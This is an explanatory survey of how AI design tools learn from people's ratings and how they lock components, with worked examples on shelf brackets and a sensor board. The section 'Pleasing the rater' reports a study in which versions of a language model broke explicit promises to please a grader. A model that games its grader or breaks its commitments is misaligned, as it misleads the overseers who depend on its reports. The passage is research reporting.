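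Designers can agree closely on narrow questions about appearance. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), two designers reached kappas of 0.93 and 0.89 on two such questions, one of which was whether two images showed the same subject. AI judges scored about 0.89 against the designers on both, but this was calculated only from items on which the designers agreed with each other, which excluded the hardest cases.

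Judgements of whole designs vary much more. Two studies measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the designs rather than from the raters. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), four professors and four senior students scored concept drawings for buildings. The correlation was only 0.157 in one phase and 0.208 in the other, even for the average of all eight judges' scores. The judges shared a rubric and had each criterion explained to them, but they hadn't practised on examples together.

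At the other extreme, *MolecularCanvas* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.94 between two medicinal chemists' ratings. They rated the final molecules that 12 participants had designed with the researchers' tool or their usual software. The chemists knew the goal of each task and considered points such as whether the molecule was valid and had kept its core scaffold. This fits the idea that a clear goal helps people agree. But there were only two raters and few molecules, and the correlation is also higher when designs differ widely in quality.

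A clear goal helps less if nobody can tell whether a candidate meets it. In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) gave four chemists 28 questions without revealing where the molecules came from. In 12 of the questions, the chemists tried to tell an AI agent's proposal from a similar compound in a real drug project, and did no better than chance. In another 11, they chose which compound to test next for a stated property goal, and favoured neither the AI's proposals nor the real compounds.

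The test compared preferences for the two sources and did not measure whether the chemists agreed with one another. Individual chemists could have had strong preferences that cancelled out. Also, four people answering 12 questions give at most 48 answers, too few to distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. Still, the chemists plausibly had little information to judge by. A chemist can spot a known toxic group in a drawing of a molecule, but can only estimate how easily the molecule will pass through a cell membrane.

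## How ratings change the next set of suggestions

An engineer's thumbs-down on a bracket can affect the list on the screen, the search in the current project, or the generator that every user of the tool shares. A tool that only filters removes the bracket from the list, perhaps along with similar ones, but produces nothing new. A tool that steers uses the rating to decide which candidates to make next for this project. Retraining is slower because the developer collects ratings from many people and only later uses them to adjust the generator's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it produces.

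A thumbs-down button may look the same whether or not it affects the next batch of suggestions. The rating may only be stored for retraining, in which case the next batch is what the engineer would have got without clicking. It may also never have an effect that the user could notice. Many generators start from random numbers, so the next batch will look different anyway, and users can easily credit the click for an improvement that happened by chance.

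Even when a tool uses ratings to choose its suggestions, the first few ratings may not change what it suggests next. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), 360 people guided a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. For the first four rounds, the program tried settings from across the whole range to gather data, regardless of people's ratings. Ratings began to affect the suggestions only in round five.

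### Rated designs as parents

Interactive evolution breeds new candidates from the ones a person likes. Mueller and Ochsendorf built a version for buildings and bridges, described in *Combining Structural Performance and Designer Preferences in Evolutionary Design Space Exploration*. Their program represents each structure as a row of numbers between 0 and 1, which might stand for the depth of a beam or the height of a joint. It generates a population of structures, calculates how well each one performs, and shows the designer the best ten. The designer picks some as parents, for any reason, including looks. The program then replaces the whole population with their offspring, and the cycle repeats until the designer is satisfied.

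Each offspring starts as a weighted average of its parents, with random weights. Suppose an engineer picks two shelf brackets whose arms have depths of 0.3 and 0.7, and the program draws weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The new depth is

(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.6.

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of parents instead of the sum of the weights, which would give 0.24. This is probably an error, since the paper also says these averages always fall between the parents' values.

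An average of the parents' values always lies between them, so the program then adds a mutation, a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The designer sets the mutation rate r between 0 and 1, and the variance of the bell curve is r/2. At r = 0.02, a typical change is a tenth of the full range, so offspring resemble their parents. At r = 0.5, it is half the range, and the choice of parents has little effect.

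The designer can also change the size of the population. With ten structures, the designer sees nearly all of them, including weak designs, but with 150 they see only the best 7%, which pushes the search towards efficient structures whatever the designer prefers. Designers often still have plenty of room to follow their own taste. In a simple truss problem (a truss is a frame of straight bars), Mueller and Ochsendorf show more than twenty designs with different shapes that perform within 30% of the best one.

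Averaging works when numerical parameters, such as beam depth, describe the design, but images from a diffusion model have no such parameters. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) instead blends the random noise from which the model made the chosen images, so that a new image can take features from several of them.

### Scores from pairwise choices

Basic interactive evolution uses a choice to pick parents and then forgets it. A preference model keeps all the choices and works out a score for each candidate. The best-known one is the Bradley-Terry model. If brackets A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

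P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. With equal scores it would be 50%.

The program starts with rough scores and, after each choice the engineer makes, adjusts them to make that choice more likely. One simple rule raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by a fixed step multiplied by the probability the model had given to the opposite result. With a step of 0.5, if the engineer picks B when the model gave A a 69% chance, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345. A falls from 1.2 to 0.855 and B rises from 0.4 to 0.745, so the predicted chance of preferring A drops to 53%. If the engineer had picked A, each score would have moved by only 0.155, and the chance would have risen to 75%. An unexpected choice therefore changes the scores more, which is useful if the engineer meant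 it but harmful if it was a misclick.

A tool also needs scores for brackets that nobody has rated. It can calculate them from properties such as arm depth and weight, and adjust that calculation after each choice, so that one choice changes the scores of all similar brackets. The neural network that Choung and colleagues trained on chemists' choices could score new molecules in this way.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The model can therefore learn which of two brackets is better, but not whether both are bad. If the tool needs that information, users have to supply it another way, for example by pressing a "neither" button or rating each bracket alone.

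When people rate designs one at a time, their idea of what deserves a 7 can drift during a session. In an experiment by Ou and colleagues, people who rated single items went through more rounds than people who chose between two items or rated several at once, partly because a list yields more information per round. Lists took longer per round, but the time per item was about the same as for pairs. The researchers recommend a ranked list that allows ties and lets people show how far apart the items are. The case for this extra detail is weaker than the case against single ratings, because with text summaries, the scores learned from such lists were not significantly better than those from ordinary ranked lists.

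### Choosing the next comparison

Preferential Bayesian optimisation chooses which designs to compare using each design's estimated score and the uncertainty in that estimate. If it always showed the two brackets with the highest scores, it would gather little information about the rest of the design space. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both values for every possible design. The uncertainty grows with distance from the designs the person has already compared. After each choice, the program updates the scores and uncertainties and looks for the most useful next comparison.

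One rule for this is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. It favours the pair whose better member has the highest expected score:

EUBO = μ_B + Δ × Φ(Δ/σ) + σ × φ(Δ/σ).

Here μ_B is the estimated score of bracket B, Δ is A's estimated score minus B's, and σ is the uncertainty about that difference. Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that value.

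Suppose bracket A is the current favourite, with an estimated score of 1.2. Bracket B looks similar and has an estimate of 1.0, with σ = 0.1. Bracket C has an odd shape and an estimate of only 0.6, but σ = 1.0. EUBO is 1.20 for A with B and 1.37 for A with C, so the tool shows A and C. C could turn out to be much better, and the engineer still has A if it doesn't. But engineers may already feel less in control when an optimiser leads the search, and C can look like proof that the tool ignored their earlier ratings.

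This kind of search wastes people's time if many of the candidates are unusable. Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, asked 40 people to steer a search towards a given car wheel. For each target, people completed 20 rounds, each time picking the closest match from four wheels. Nine settings defined a wheel, giving 2.45 million possible combinations. Only 30,502 of these, or 1.2%, passed basic geometry checks and a simple stress simulation.

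The researchers trained a model on the wheels that passed, which reduced the nine settings to five. On average, people got closer to the target with the five settings than with the original nine, and they saw more wheels with valid shapes. In simulations, reducing the settings without screening first made the search worse than keeping all nine. But every target came from the screened set, so the study couldn't show what the screening had lost. Owaki and colleagues warn that the screening may exclude unconventional designs worth having.

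### Learning taste while a requirement holds

Screening in advance is harder when the design space is too large to test. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, May 2025) describes a method that learns a designer's taste and a performance constraint during the same search. The paper applies it to online banner ads, which should look good but also need a decent click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

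Their preliminary study shows why they didn't leave the click-through rate to the designers. Twelve professionals ranked the three ads in each of three sets, first by taste and then by expected click-through rate. The ads had already run online, so the researchers knew the real rates. Only 3 of the 36 predicted rankings were correct, while random guessing would have got about 6 right. In two of the three sets, the ad most designers liked best had the lowest rate. Three sets are too few to conclude that attractive ads get fewer clicks, but a tool that learned only from these designers' taste could not have reliably kept the rate up.

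In the full system, the designer repeatedly picks the better-looking of two versions of an ad. A separate model, trained on past ads, predicts the click-through rate of each version. To choose the next pair, the optimiser multiplies EUBO by the probability that both versions meet the threshold. The same rule would work for the shelf brackets if the requirement were a load test. Suppose A has a 95% chance of passing, B has 90% and the odd-looking C has 50%. The results are

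- A with B: 1.20 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 1.03
- A with C: 1.37 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.65

so the tool now shows A and B. One oddity is that multiplication gives a meaning to the zero point of the scores, although people's choices only determine the differences between them. How heavily the constraint counts against taste is therefore partly arbitrary.

In a simulated banner task, about 90% of the suggested ads met the threshold, so the method strongly favoured such ads but did not guarantee them. The threshold was fairly easy to meet because it was the average predicted rate of random colourings. The method needed some random colourings to learn from before the search began. The main test used 1,000, though 50 worked about as well. Without any, the method did no better than simpler ones, including one that ignored the threshold.

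Eleven professional ad designers then tried the system, making 50 choices per task. In one version, they judged only by taste while the system handled the click-through rate. In the other, they had to consider both themselves. Most preferred the first version, and one complained that the second had kept offering "ridiculously bad ones". However, the researchers had told the designers that the prediction model was validated, and they did not run the finished ads online, so it is unknown whether the ads would get more clicks.

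A tool can also combine taste and performance in one total. In *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026), people customised a joystick over ten rounds. Each participant first decided how much comfort should count relative to task performance, and the optimiser used the weighted total to choose the next configuration. High comfort can therefore make up for poor performance. That is reasonable for a joystick, but a high rating for appearance shouldn't make up for a shelf bracket's failure to hold the required 500 newtons.

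### Learning from edits

When a designer only chooses between two screens, the tool gets no information about what to change. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a plug-in for the drawing program Figma that also learns from designers' edits. It is intended for apps in which a language model generates new screens during use. The designer can't check all of those screens in advance, so the generator has to learn the app's style. The plug-in stores what it has learned in a set of reference screens, a file of written design rules, and a scorer that measures how well a new screen matches the style.

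In GUIDE, the designer first describes a screen, such as a page for booking a gym. A language model produces eight candidates, two from each of four versions of the rules. The designer picks one candidate and edits it. GUIDE then keeps the version of the rules that produced that candidate and adds the finished screen to the references. Next, a language model compares the screen before and after the edits and writes four new versions of the rules, each with a different guess at what the designer meant. The designer's next request uses these new rules and the updated references.

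GUIDE also updates the scorer, but the designer doesn't see the effect straight away because the scorer isn't used during design work. Later, the finished system generates eight screens and uses the scorer to automatically pick the best one for the app's user.

Twelve practitioners each used GUIDE on two apps, designing four screens per app and making about 28 edits per screen. They then compared screens from the system before and after their feedback, without knowing which was which. They preferred the updated system in 61.5% of the 239 comparisons that had a winner. Eight people favoured it overall, three were evenly split and one favoured the original. The feedback modestly improved the system, as judged by each person's own taste. Two participants who started with the same app ended up with visibly different styles, as one would expect from how much designers disagree.

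One participant repeatedly made edits that later screens didn't reflect, and another wished the tool would "consider what changes I am making more directly". Others wanted to attach comments to their edits, or to set lasting rules so they wouldn't have to keep correcting the same problem. Lee and colleagues don't establish why particular edits failed, but there are at least two possible causes. The language model that turns an edit into a rule could misinterpret the edit. If a designer rounds the corners of one button, for example, the edit alone doesn't show whether all buttons should have round corners. The generator could also fail to follow the resulting rule.

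The scorer also learned slowly. By the last round, it ranked the designer's chosen candidate above a rejected one 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, which used the same screens to judge every round, it reached 59.6%. These results came from updating the scorer with both chosen and rejected candidates. When the researchers updated it only by adding finished screens to its references, it eventually did worse in the second test than with no updates.

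People didn't always pick the candidate that best matched the style. One participant preferred candidates that already handled the hard-to-build parts well, because the rest would be easy to fix. GUIDE couldn't distinguish this preference from liking the style.

### Retraining the generator

Lee and colleagues left the language model's weights alone because changing them during a design session would have been too slow and expensive. Fine-tuning does change the weights. Developers typically collect a large number of choices and train a scoring model on them, often with the Bradley-Terry formula. The generator then produces new candidates, the scoring model scores them, and a training program adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring candidates more likely. To stop the generator from changing too much, developers usually include a penalty:

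maximise (average score) − β × (distance from the original generator),

where a larger β keeps the new generator closer to the old one. After many rounds of this, the generator tends to produce designs that people would rate highly, even for a user who has never rated anything. If the ratings came mostly from people who like heavy, solid-looking brackets, everyone else will get more of those too.

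Some tools let a person check ratings before they affect the generator. *DesignBridge* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fashion tool in which customers mark the parts of a garment they like or dislike. Designers then review this feedback and choose which images to use to fine-tune the generator.

### Fatigue and narrowing

People get tired of rating things. Takagi's 1998 survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, called fatigue the biggest problem with interactive evolution and put the practical limit at ten to twenty generations. An evolutionary search without a human rater often needs tens or hundreds. Easier questions help. The ad designers took about four seconds per choice, so 50 choices took roughly three and a half minutes. But if an engineer needs a minute to inspect the stresses in each pair of brackets, 50 choices will take 50 minutes.

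Takagi thought inconsistent ratings from the same person did little harm, because people are usually looking for a good area of the design space rather than one exact point. This argument is more convincing for the colour of a car than for a bracket whose neck would break if it were slightly thinner.

Several methods reduce the number of ratings people have to give. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) uses a model to predict the user's scores. *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008) has people rate a few representative candidates and estimates the scores of the others. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) replaces the human rater with an AI model, which compares two images at a time and picks the one that looks more like the subject or seems likely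 to evolve into it. With any of these methods, though, a wrong prediction can steer the search without anyone noticing.

Early ratings can also narrow the search too soon. If the first brackets an engineer picks all have straight arms, their offspring will mostly have straight arms too, and with a low mutation rate a curved arm may never appear for the engineer to pick. Mueller and Ochsendorf try to prevent this by removing designs that are too similar to one another from the ten on display, with a stricter standard when the mutation rate is high. Preferential Bayesian optimisation is less prone to the problem because it also favours designs whose ratings are hard to predict.

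A tool that learns from ratings usually assumes that the person wants the same thing throughout. Suga and colleagues found that preferences changed easily during a session, and some of the practitioners who tested GUIDE got new ideas from the candidates it showed them. Ou and colleagues point out that people can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. A tool can give recent ratings more weight or let the engineer delete old ones, but an engineer who doesn't know that old ratings still count has no reason to delete them.

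### Ratings without reasons

A single score doesn't record the reason for it. An engineer may reject three brackets because a screwdriver won't fit behind them. If all three are also heavy, the tool may treat weight as the problem and suggest lighter brackets that still leave no room for a screwdriver. More ratings would eventually show which was the problem, provided that the tool happened to suggest some heavy brackets with enough room. A short comment would give the reason directly, if the tool can use comments. Marking the offending part, as customers do in the fashion tool by Shao and colleagues, at least narrows down the possible reasons.

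The same problem affects people reading the tool's scores. *EvoMaestro* (2026) is a system for steering a language model as it evolves computer programs. In interviews for the project, users said they couldn't tell from raw code and scores what strategy each candidate was using. They had plenty of information on screen but struggled to see which candidates were promising. An engineer who sees only that one bracket scores 1.2 and another 0.4 faces much the same difficulty.

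### Pleasing the rater

Training a generator on ratings rewards anything that raises them, whether or not it improves the design. If engineers rate brackets from pictures, for example, the generator may learn to produce smooth, symmetrical brackets that are weaker than the plain ones. This is a realistic worry, since people choosing from renderings in the drone experiment did worse than chance.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of a related problem in language models. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and used made-up documents to teach them either that their grader rewarded finishing the task or that it rewarded honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise to finish the task 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and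 9% of the time when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

A bracket generator can go wrong in a similar way even without information about who is rating it, because training alone can favour good-looking brackets. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the load separately, so that a high rating can't make up for a failed test. Iwai and colleagues did roughly this with the click-through rate, but their system checked only the predicted rate, so an ad whose rate the model overestimated could still have passed.

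## How a component is locked while the rest is redesigned

Ratings steer a tool towards designs that a person likes, but they don't guarantee that any particular part will be kept in the next run. An engineer who has already written software for a board's controller chip needs that exact chip in every new candidate design, however good the alternatives are. Many tools offer locks for this purpose. A *hard lock* is a constraint that the tool enforces, so the generator cannot break it. A *soft lock* is an instruction or preference that the generator may fail to follow.

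### The price of a lock

A hard lock adds one constraint to the problem. Suppose a design consists of several choices, x = (x_1, x_2, …), and f(x) is its cost. Without locks, the tool solves

minimise f(x), subject to x ∈ F,

where F is the set of designs that meet every requirement. With locks, it solves

minimise f(x), subject to x ∈ F and x_i = c_i for each locked part i,

where c_i is the part that the engineer wants to keep in position i.

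Every design allowed in the locked problem is also allowed in the original one, so a lock only removes options. The cheapest design in part of a set can't be cheaper than the cheapest design in the whole set. Locking therefore cannot improve the best achievable cost, and the difference is the price of the lock:

price = (lowest cost with the lock) − (lowest cost without it).

Locking a part adds no cost if a lowest-cost design already contains it. If no valid design contains the part, the added cost is infinite by convention.

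A hypothetical battery-powered sensor board needs a controller, a radio, and a voltage regulator that supplies current to both. There are two options for each part.

| Part | Cost | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | $2 | draws 60 mA |
| Controller B | $3 | draws 20 mA |
| Standard radio | $3 | draws 70 mA |
| Low-power radio | $5 | draws 30 mA |
| Small regulator | $1 | supplies up to 100 mA |
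| Large regulator | $4 | supplies up to 150 mA |

The only requirement is that the regulator can supply the controller and radio together. There are eight possible boards, but only the cheapest adequate regulator needs to be considered for each pair of controller and radio.

| Controller | Radio | Total current | Regulator | Board cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 130 mA | Large | $9 |
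| A | Low-power | 90 mA | Small | $8 |
| B | Standard | 90 mA | Small | $7 |
| B | Low-power | 50 mA | Small | $9 |

The cheapest valid board costs $7 and uses controller B. If the engineer locks controller A, the cheapest valid board costs $8, so the lock adds $1. Controller A is $1 cheaper than B, but it draws 40 mA more, and the cheapest way to make up for that is a radio that costs $2 more.

An engineer with ten locks can't find the price of the whole set by pricing each lock alone. Locking controller A alone costs $1, and locking the standard radio alone costs nothing because the $7 board already has it. Locking both costs $2, because the board then needs the large regulator. Locking the low-power radio alone also costs $1, but locking it together with controller A still costs only $1 in total, because the same $8 board contains both.

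The calculated cost of locking a component includes only the factors in the tool's objective. If the company plans to make 5,000 boards, locking controller A costs $5,000, which may be much less than rewriting the software for controller B. The engineer has to supply the software cost because the tool calculates only the cost of locking.

An engineer can measure how much a lock worsens the design by running the tool once with the lock and once without, then comparing the results. The measurement is exact only if the tool finds the true optimum both times. Many optimisers stop at a local minimum or run out of time, and a lock leaves them less to search, so the locked run may find a better design than the unlocked one. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, but it does show that the unlocked search missed a better design.

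### When no valid design remains

Now suppose the team chooses a smaller battery, so the controller and radio together may draw at most 80 mA. With controller A locked, even the low-power radio brings the total to 90 mA, so no valid board remains. Without the lock, controller B with the low-power radio would still work, at $9. The engineer hasn't changed the lock, which added $1 to the board's cost before the battery change.

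An engineer told only that no solution exists still needs to know which conditions clash and which ones to give up. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) defines both kinds of group for logical formulas, and the definitions apply directly to locks. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of conditions that cannot all hold, though removing any one of them would let the others hold. Here it consists of the lock on controller A and the 80 mA limit. A minimal correction subset is a group of conditions whose removal lets all the remaining ones hold, with nothing removed unnecessarily. Here it could be either the lock or the limit.

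With more locks, the two ideas come apart. Suppose the engineer has also locked the standard radio, which draws at least 90 mA with either controller. There are now two separate conflicts:

- the lock on controller A and the 80 mA limit
- the lock on the standard radio and the 80 mA limit

A correction must remove at least one condition from each conflict. The engineer can drop the limit, which resolves both conflicts, or release both locks, since releasing only one leaves the other conflict in place. In general, the minimal correction subsets are exactly the sets that contain at least one condition from every conflict and no redundant conditions.

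A program can find a conflict by deleting conditions one at a time. It starts with both locks and the limit, which no board can satisfy together. It removes the lock on controller A, but the radio lock and the limit still conflict, so it leaves the controller lock out. Removing either the radio lock or the limit would then make a valid board possible, so the program keeps both and reports them as the conflict. The report omits controller A, which also conflicts with the limit, so an engineer who releases only the radio will get a second error on the next run. If the program had tried the locks in the other order, it would have reported the controller first.

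Commercial optimisers such as Gurobi offer the same kind of analysis. Gurobi calls the result an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) and warns that it may not be the smallest set of conflicting constraints in the problem. The report can also be long and hard to read. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* recommends separating what the user can change from what is fixed. For the sensor board, the report could omit the current each chip draws, which nobody on the team can change, and list only the locks and the battery limit.

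### CELUS: selected or locked

CELUS is an online platform for designing circuits. An engineer draws a diagram of linked functional blocks, such as a sensor and a power supply, then clicks "Find Solutions" to search for a ready-made circuit, called a CUBO, for each block. According to CELUS's *Design Canvas*, the platform picks a recommended circuit for each block by default, and the engineer can select another.

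According to CELUS's *Explore and select the CUBO™*, a locked circuit stays in place on the next run, while one that is only selected may change if the constraints have changed. If the sensor board's engineer had only selected controller A, the next run after the battery limit was added could replace it with B. If the engineer had locked A, runs would end in an error until someone released the lock or changed the requirements. Only one circuit per block can be locked, and locking it disables the buttons for selecting others.

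In May 2025, CELUS (2025) announced that its search now gives more weight to existing selections and locks on every run. A selection is therefore something like a soft lock, which the search considers but can still replace. An engineer may mistake it for a hard lock, which is a particular risk because the undo button can't reverse "Find Solutions". After each run, a purple icon marks the blocks whose circuits have changed, so engineers can check there for replaced selections.

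CELUS improved its error messages in late 2025, and its release notes, *New in Platform* (2025), show two ways of handling a conflict. In the 5 November notes, a run still finished when a block's function and port were incompatible, but it left the problematic interface out of the solution and marked it with a dotted line. The 19 November notes introduced messages identifying the locked circuits that prevented a solution. According to the same notes, incompatible links could also block a run, and if a lock and a link were both at fault, the engineer had to fix both. By 3 December, CELUS was calling these messages "Lock Suggestion" and "Link Suggestion", and clicking one helped the user find the problem on the diagram.

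An engineer will notice a failed run but could mistake a run that finishes without one of the connections for a success. The lock message can also mislead, because it points to the lock when a requirement may be equally responsible. The engineer could release controller A without checking whether the 80 mA limit was right.

### Quilter: whatever is already on the board

Quilter automates a later step, placing components on a circuit board and routing the copper traces between them. According to Quilter's *Pre-placed components*, any component inside the board outline when the engineer uploads the file is locked in its position and orientation. Quilter places the components left outside the outline. It won't move a pre-placed component even if that component prevents it from finishing the layout.

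Quilter gives three reasons for placing a part by hand. A connector may have to line up with a hole in the case. A part may need careful positioning because of a physical effect that Quilter doesn't yet model. Or the engineer may like only part of a candidate, in which case they can download it, keep the good placements and traces, remove the rest and resubmit it. Locks then build up over several rounds, and each new round has to work around them.

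Because position alone locks an item, an engineer can lock one by accident. Quilter's *Placement Guide* warns that stray vias, the small plated holes that join copper layers, will block component placement where they sit, because Quilter treats them as intentional. The rule can also confuse people who expect the tool to add missing components. In the Quilter forum thread *Partially populated board*, fabian described uploading a partly finished board and getting back "just some random ground vias" instead of the missing components. The reply was that those components had to be in the file already, outside the board outline.

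Traces follow almost the same rule, with one exception. According to Quilter's *Pre-routed traces*, existing traces keep their paths, but Quilter deletes copper on the board's internal layers unless the user has chosen to preserve the stack-up (the arrangement of layers). Quilter tries several stack-ups, and old internal copper may not suit a new one. An engineer who routed a signal on an inner layer and missed that setting would lose the work. The returned board is in the same file format as the upload, so the engineer could find the change by comparing the two files.

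Quilter also allows looser control than a fixed position. From least to most restrictive, an engineer can:

- let Quilter group parts that the schematic connects directly
- place one part of a group as an anchor, so that the others stay near it
- draw a region that a group of parts must stay inside
- fix every part by hand

The guide warns that more specific instructions leave Quilter less freedom to find a better routing, which is the drawback of locking a component. Its preferred method is to define a group without drawing a region for it, then place one or two of the group's parts on the board. The other parts stay close by, but Quilter can still arrange them.

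When locked components leave too little room, the layout is usually left unfinished. Quilter's *Create board designs in hours, not weeks* counts a board as successful only if every part is placed and routed, the board breaks no design rules, and a factory could make it. Engineers can also open the failed candidates, which may help them find the part that was in the way.

### Scout: keeping and preventing properties

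Scout, a phone-screen tool from 2020, locks properties of a layout instead of whole components. Its "Keep" button adds an equality constraint, such as arrangement = horizontal for a group of icons, and "Prevent" adds an inequality, arrangement ≠ horizontal. A designer can also keep several values, such as horizontal or vertical, and let the solver choose between them. The best layout under this looser lock never scores worse than the best layout under a lock on one of those values, because the looser lock allows every layout that the stricter one does and possibly others.

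Scout checks each layout on the screen against the designer's new constraint. Suppose a layout shows the icons in a column. The Z3 solver finds that arrangement = vertical, which describes that layout, conflicts with the designer's new equation. Z3 returns the conflicting clauses, known as an unsat core, and Scout uses them to highlight the designer's instruction. Swearngin and colleagues describe the core as the smallest set of clauses that cannot be satisfied together, but Z3 doesn't guarantee the smallest set by default, so Scout may also highlight an instruction that isn't needed for the conflict.

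To repair the layout, Scout removes one of the layout's own values that appears in the core, in this case the vertical arrangement, and tries again. If the icons are now too wide for the screen, a new core will include other values, such as their sizes, and Scout removes one of those. It repeats this until the layout is valid, keeping the designer's instructions in force throughout. Scout stops repairing and generating layouts once more than 50 valid ones are on the screen, to avoid overwhelming the designer.

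Swearngin and colleagues tested Scout with 18 designers, half of whom had at least a year of professional experience. The designers worked on two screens, a social media profile and a weather screen. Each designer made three alternative layouts for one screen with Scout and three for the other with Adobe XD, an ordinary drawing program. They had 30 minutes per task, and spent the last 10 minutes of the Scout task refining their layouts in Adobe XD.

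A designer's three layouts differed from each other 12% more with Scout, measured by how far elements moved and how much their sizes changed. The layouts also differed more from the original screen, by 15% on average. Less experienced designers' layouts were 35% further from the original with Scout, while professionals' layouts were 2% closer to it. Two independent designers gave the Scout layouts an average quality score of 5.37 out of 8, compared with 5.73 for the others. This difference was not statistically significant, though that doesn't show that the quality was equal. The researchers suggest that setting up Scout left people less time to refine their layouts.

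The study tested the whole system, of which locks were a small part. Thirteen of the 18 designers had at least one "Keep" or "Prevent" instruction at the end, but these made up only 17% of all their instructions, or fewer than two per designer. The rest were mostly about grouping, order and emphasis. In interviews, 11 designers described a "mix and match" approach: they either kept a feature they liked to see it with other arrangements or combined parts of several layouts by hand. Locks fit that approach, but the 12% gain could have come from seeing an average of 97 generated layouts alone.

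### What holds a lock in place

A lock's strength depends on what would stop a change to the component and whether anyone would find out if it changed, so calling something a lock doesn't show how strong it is.

A mask lets a tool regenerate one area of a picture while the rest is meant to stay the same. *SketchConcept* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses masks in a system for drawing product concepts, such as a pickup truck or a toy gun. The system divides a picture into components, and the user picks a new version of one or sketches a replacement. An image model, DALL-E 2, then redraws that component. Even with a mask, an image model can alter pixels just outside the area being redrawn. A program can prevent this by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask, and subtracting one picture from the other will then show whether anything there has changed.

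An accurately drawn mask can still protect the wrong component. In tests by Duan and colleagues, the system's outlines of components overlapped the correct ones by about 94%. A language model then matched each function to a component, and it was right for 81% of toy-gun barrels and 85% of car windscreens. When it's wrong, the system may redraw a component that the user wanted to keep. Newer models may do better. A mask also locks only appearance. If the user puts larger wheels on a truck, the locked wheel arches may no longer leave room for them, although no pixel outside the mask has changed.

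For a three-dimensional part, locking can be a true constraint. To protect the material around a shelf bracket's bolt holes, a topology optimiser can fix the density of the elements there at 1 and update only the others. The optimiser then cannot remove those elements, and a check of the final densities would confirm that they remain.

In drug design, chemists often want to keep a molecule's scaffold, the core structure to which other groups attach. MolecularCanvas, which Dong and colleagues built, lets a chemist select atoms in a drawing and mark them as "Anchor" to preserve them or "Avoid" to discourage changes there. The tool records exactly which atoms the chemist selected, so the model doesn't have to work out what "keep this ring" refers to. The generation then goes through several steps:

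1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes an edit plan, such as replacing the chlorine atom at a given position with fluorine.
2. The system checks the plan against the chemist's marks and discards edits that conflict with them.
3. RDKit, a chemistry program, carries out the remaining edits.
4. The system removes chemically impossible molecules and near-duplicates, then scores the rest on how well they meet the chemist's requirements.

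Each remaining candidate appears on a card, with unmet requirements in red. Ordinary code checks both the plan and the result, so the system does not rely only on the model following instructions. Checking the plan first is useful because it is easier to see that an edit touches atom 12 than to work out afterwards which atom in a new molecule used to be atom 12.

The safeguards still let some breaches through. In logs from a study with 12 users, 95% of the model's outputs contained a plan that the program could carry out, 57% of the resulting candidates passed the filters for validity and variety, and 91% of those met the structural constraints. Multiplying the three gives 49%, or about two attempts for each usable candidate. The 91% figure matters most for locks. The other 9% of the filtered molecules broke at least one structural constraint, so a chemist should read the red warnings. Elsewhere,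 the paper describes the checks as ensuring that users see only candidates that satisfy the constraints, which is hard to reconcile with both the logs and the warnings.

Dong and colleagues compared MolecularCanvas with participants' usual software. Participants rated it 4.50 on a five-point scale for helping them express their preferences, compared with 3.25 for their usual tools. Two medicinal chemists also scored the final molecules made with MolecularCanvas higher, at 0.73 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool differed in many other ways, such as displaying predicted properties and keeping a history, so the study can't show how much the anchors contributed.

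The anchors also cover only what the tool represents. MolecularCanvas works mainly with flat drawings and text codes for molecules, and the researchers say the language model has trouble with details such as handedness, where two molecules have the same atoms and bonds but are mirror images. A scaffold could keep every anchored atom and still fit its target protein differently because of a change elsewhere.

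Pinned notes are a much weaker constraint. In Superdesign, a tool whose AI agent drafts interfaces, a user can pin a written note or an earlier design. Superdesign's *Pinned Context* explains that the agent then receives the pinned material with every request, along with an optional instruction about how strictly to follow it. If a user pins a rule that every page must have the company's blue header, the tool guarantees that the model receives the rule, but the model can still draw a green header. Someone would have to notice the colour or write a separate check for it. Such a check is simple to write for a colour code but much harder for a friendly tone.

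Son and colleagues gave CAD agents the option of writing a blueprint before any CAD code. The blueprint is a structured file that lists loads, materials and the basic shapes that make up each part. One of its purposes is "envelope and interface locking", in which the agent records the faces where parts meet, the pattern of bolt holes and the space that must stay clear. A separate program can then measure the finished part and compare it with the dimensions in the blueprint.

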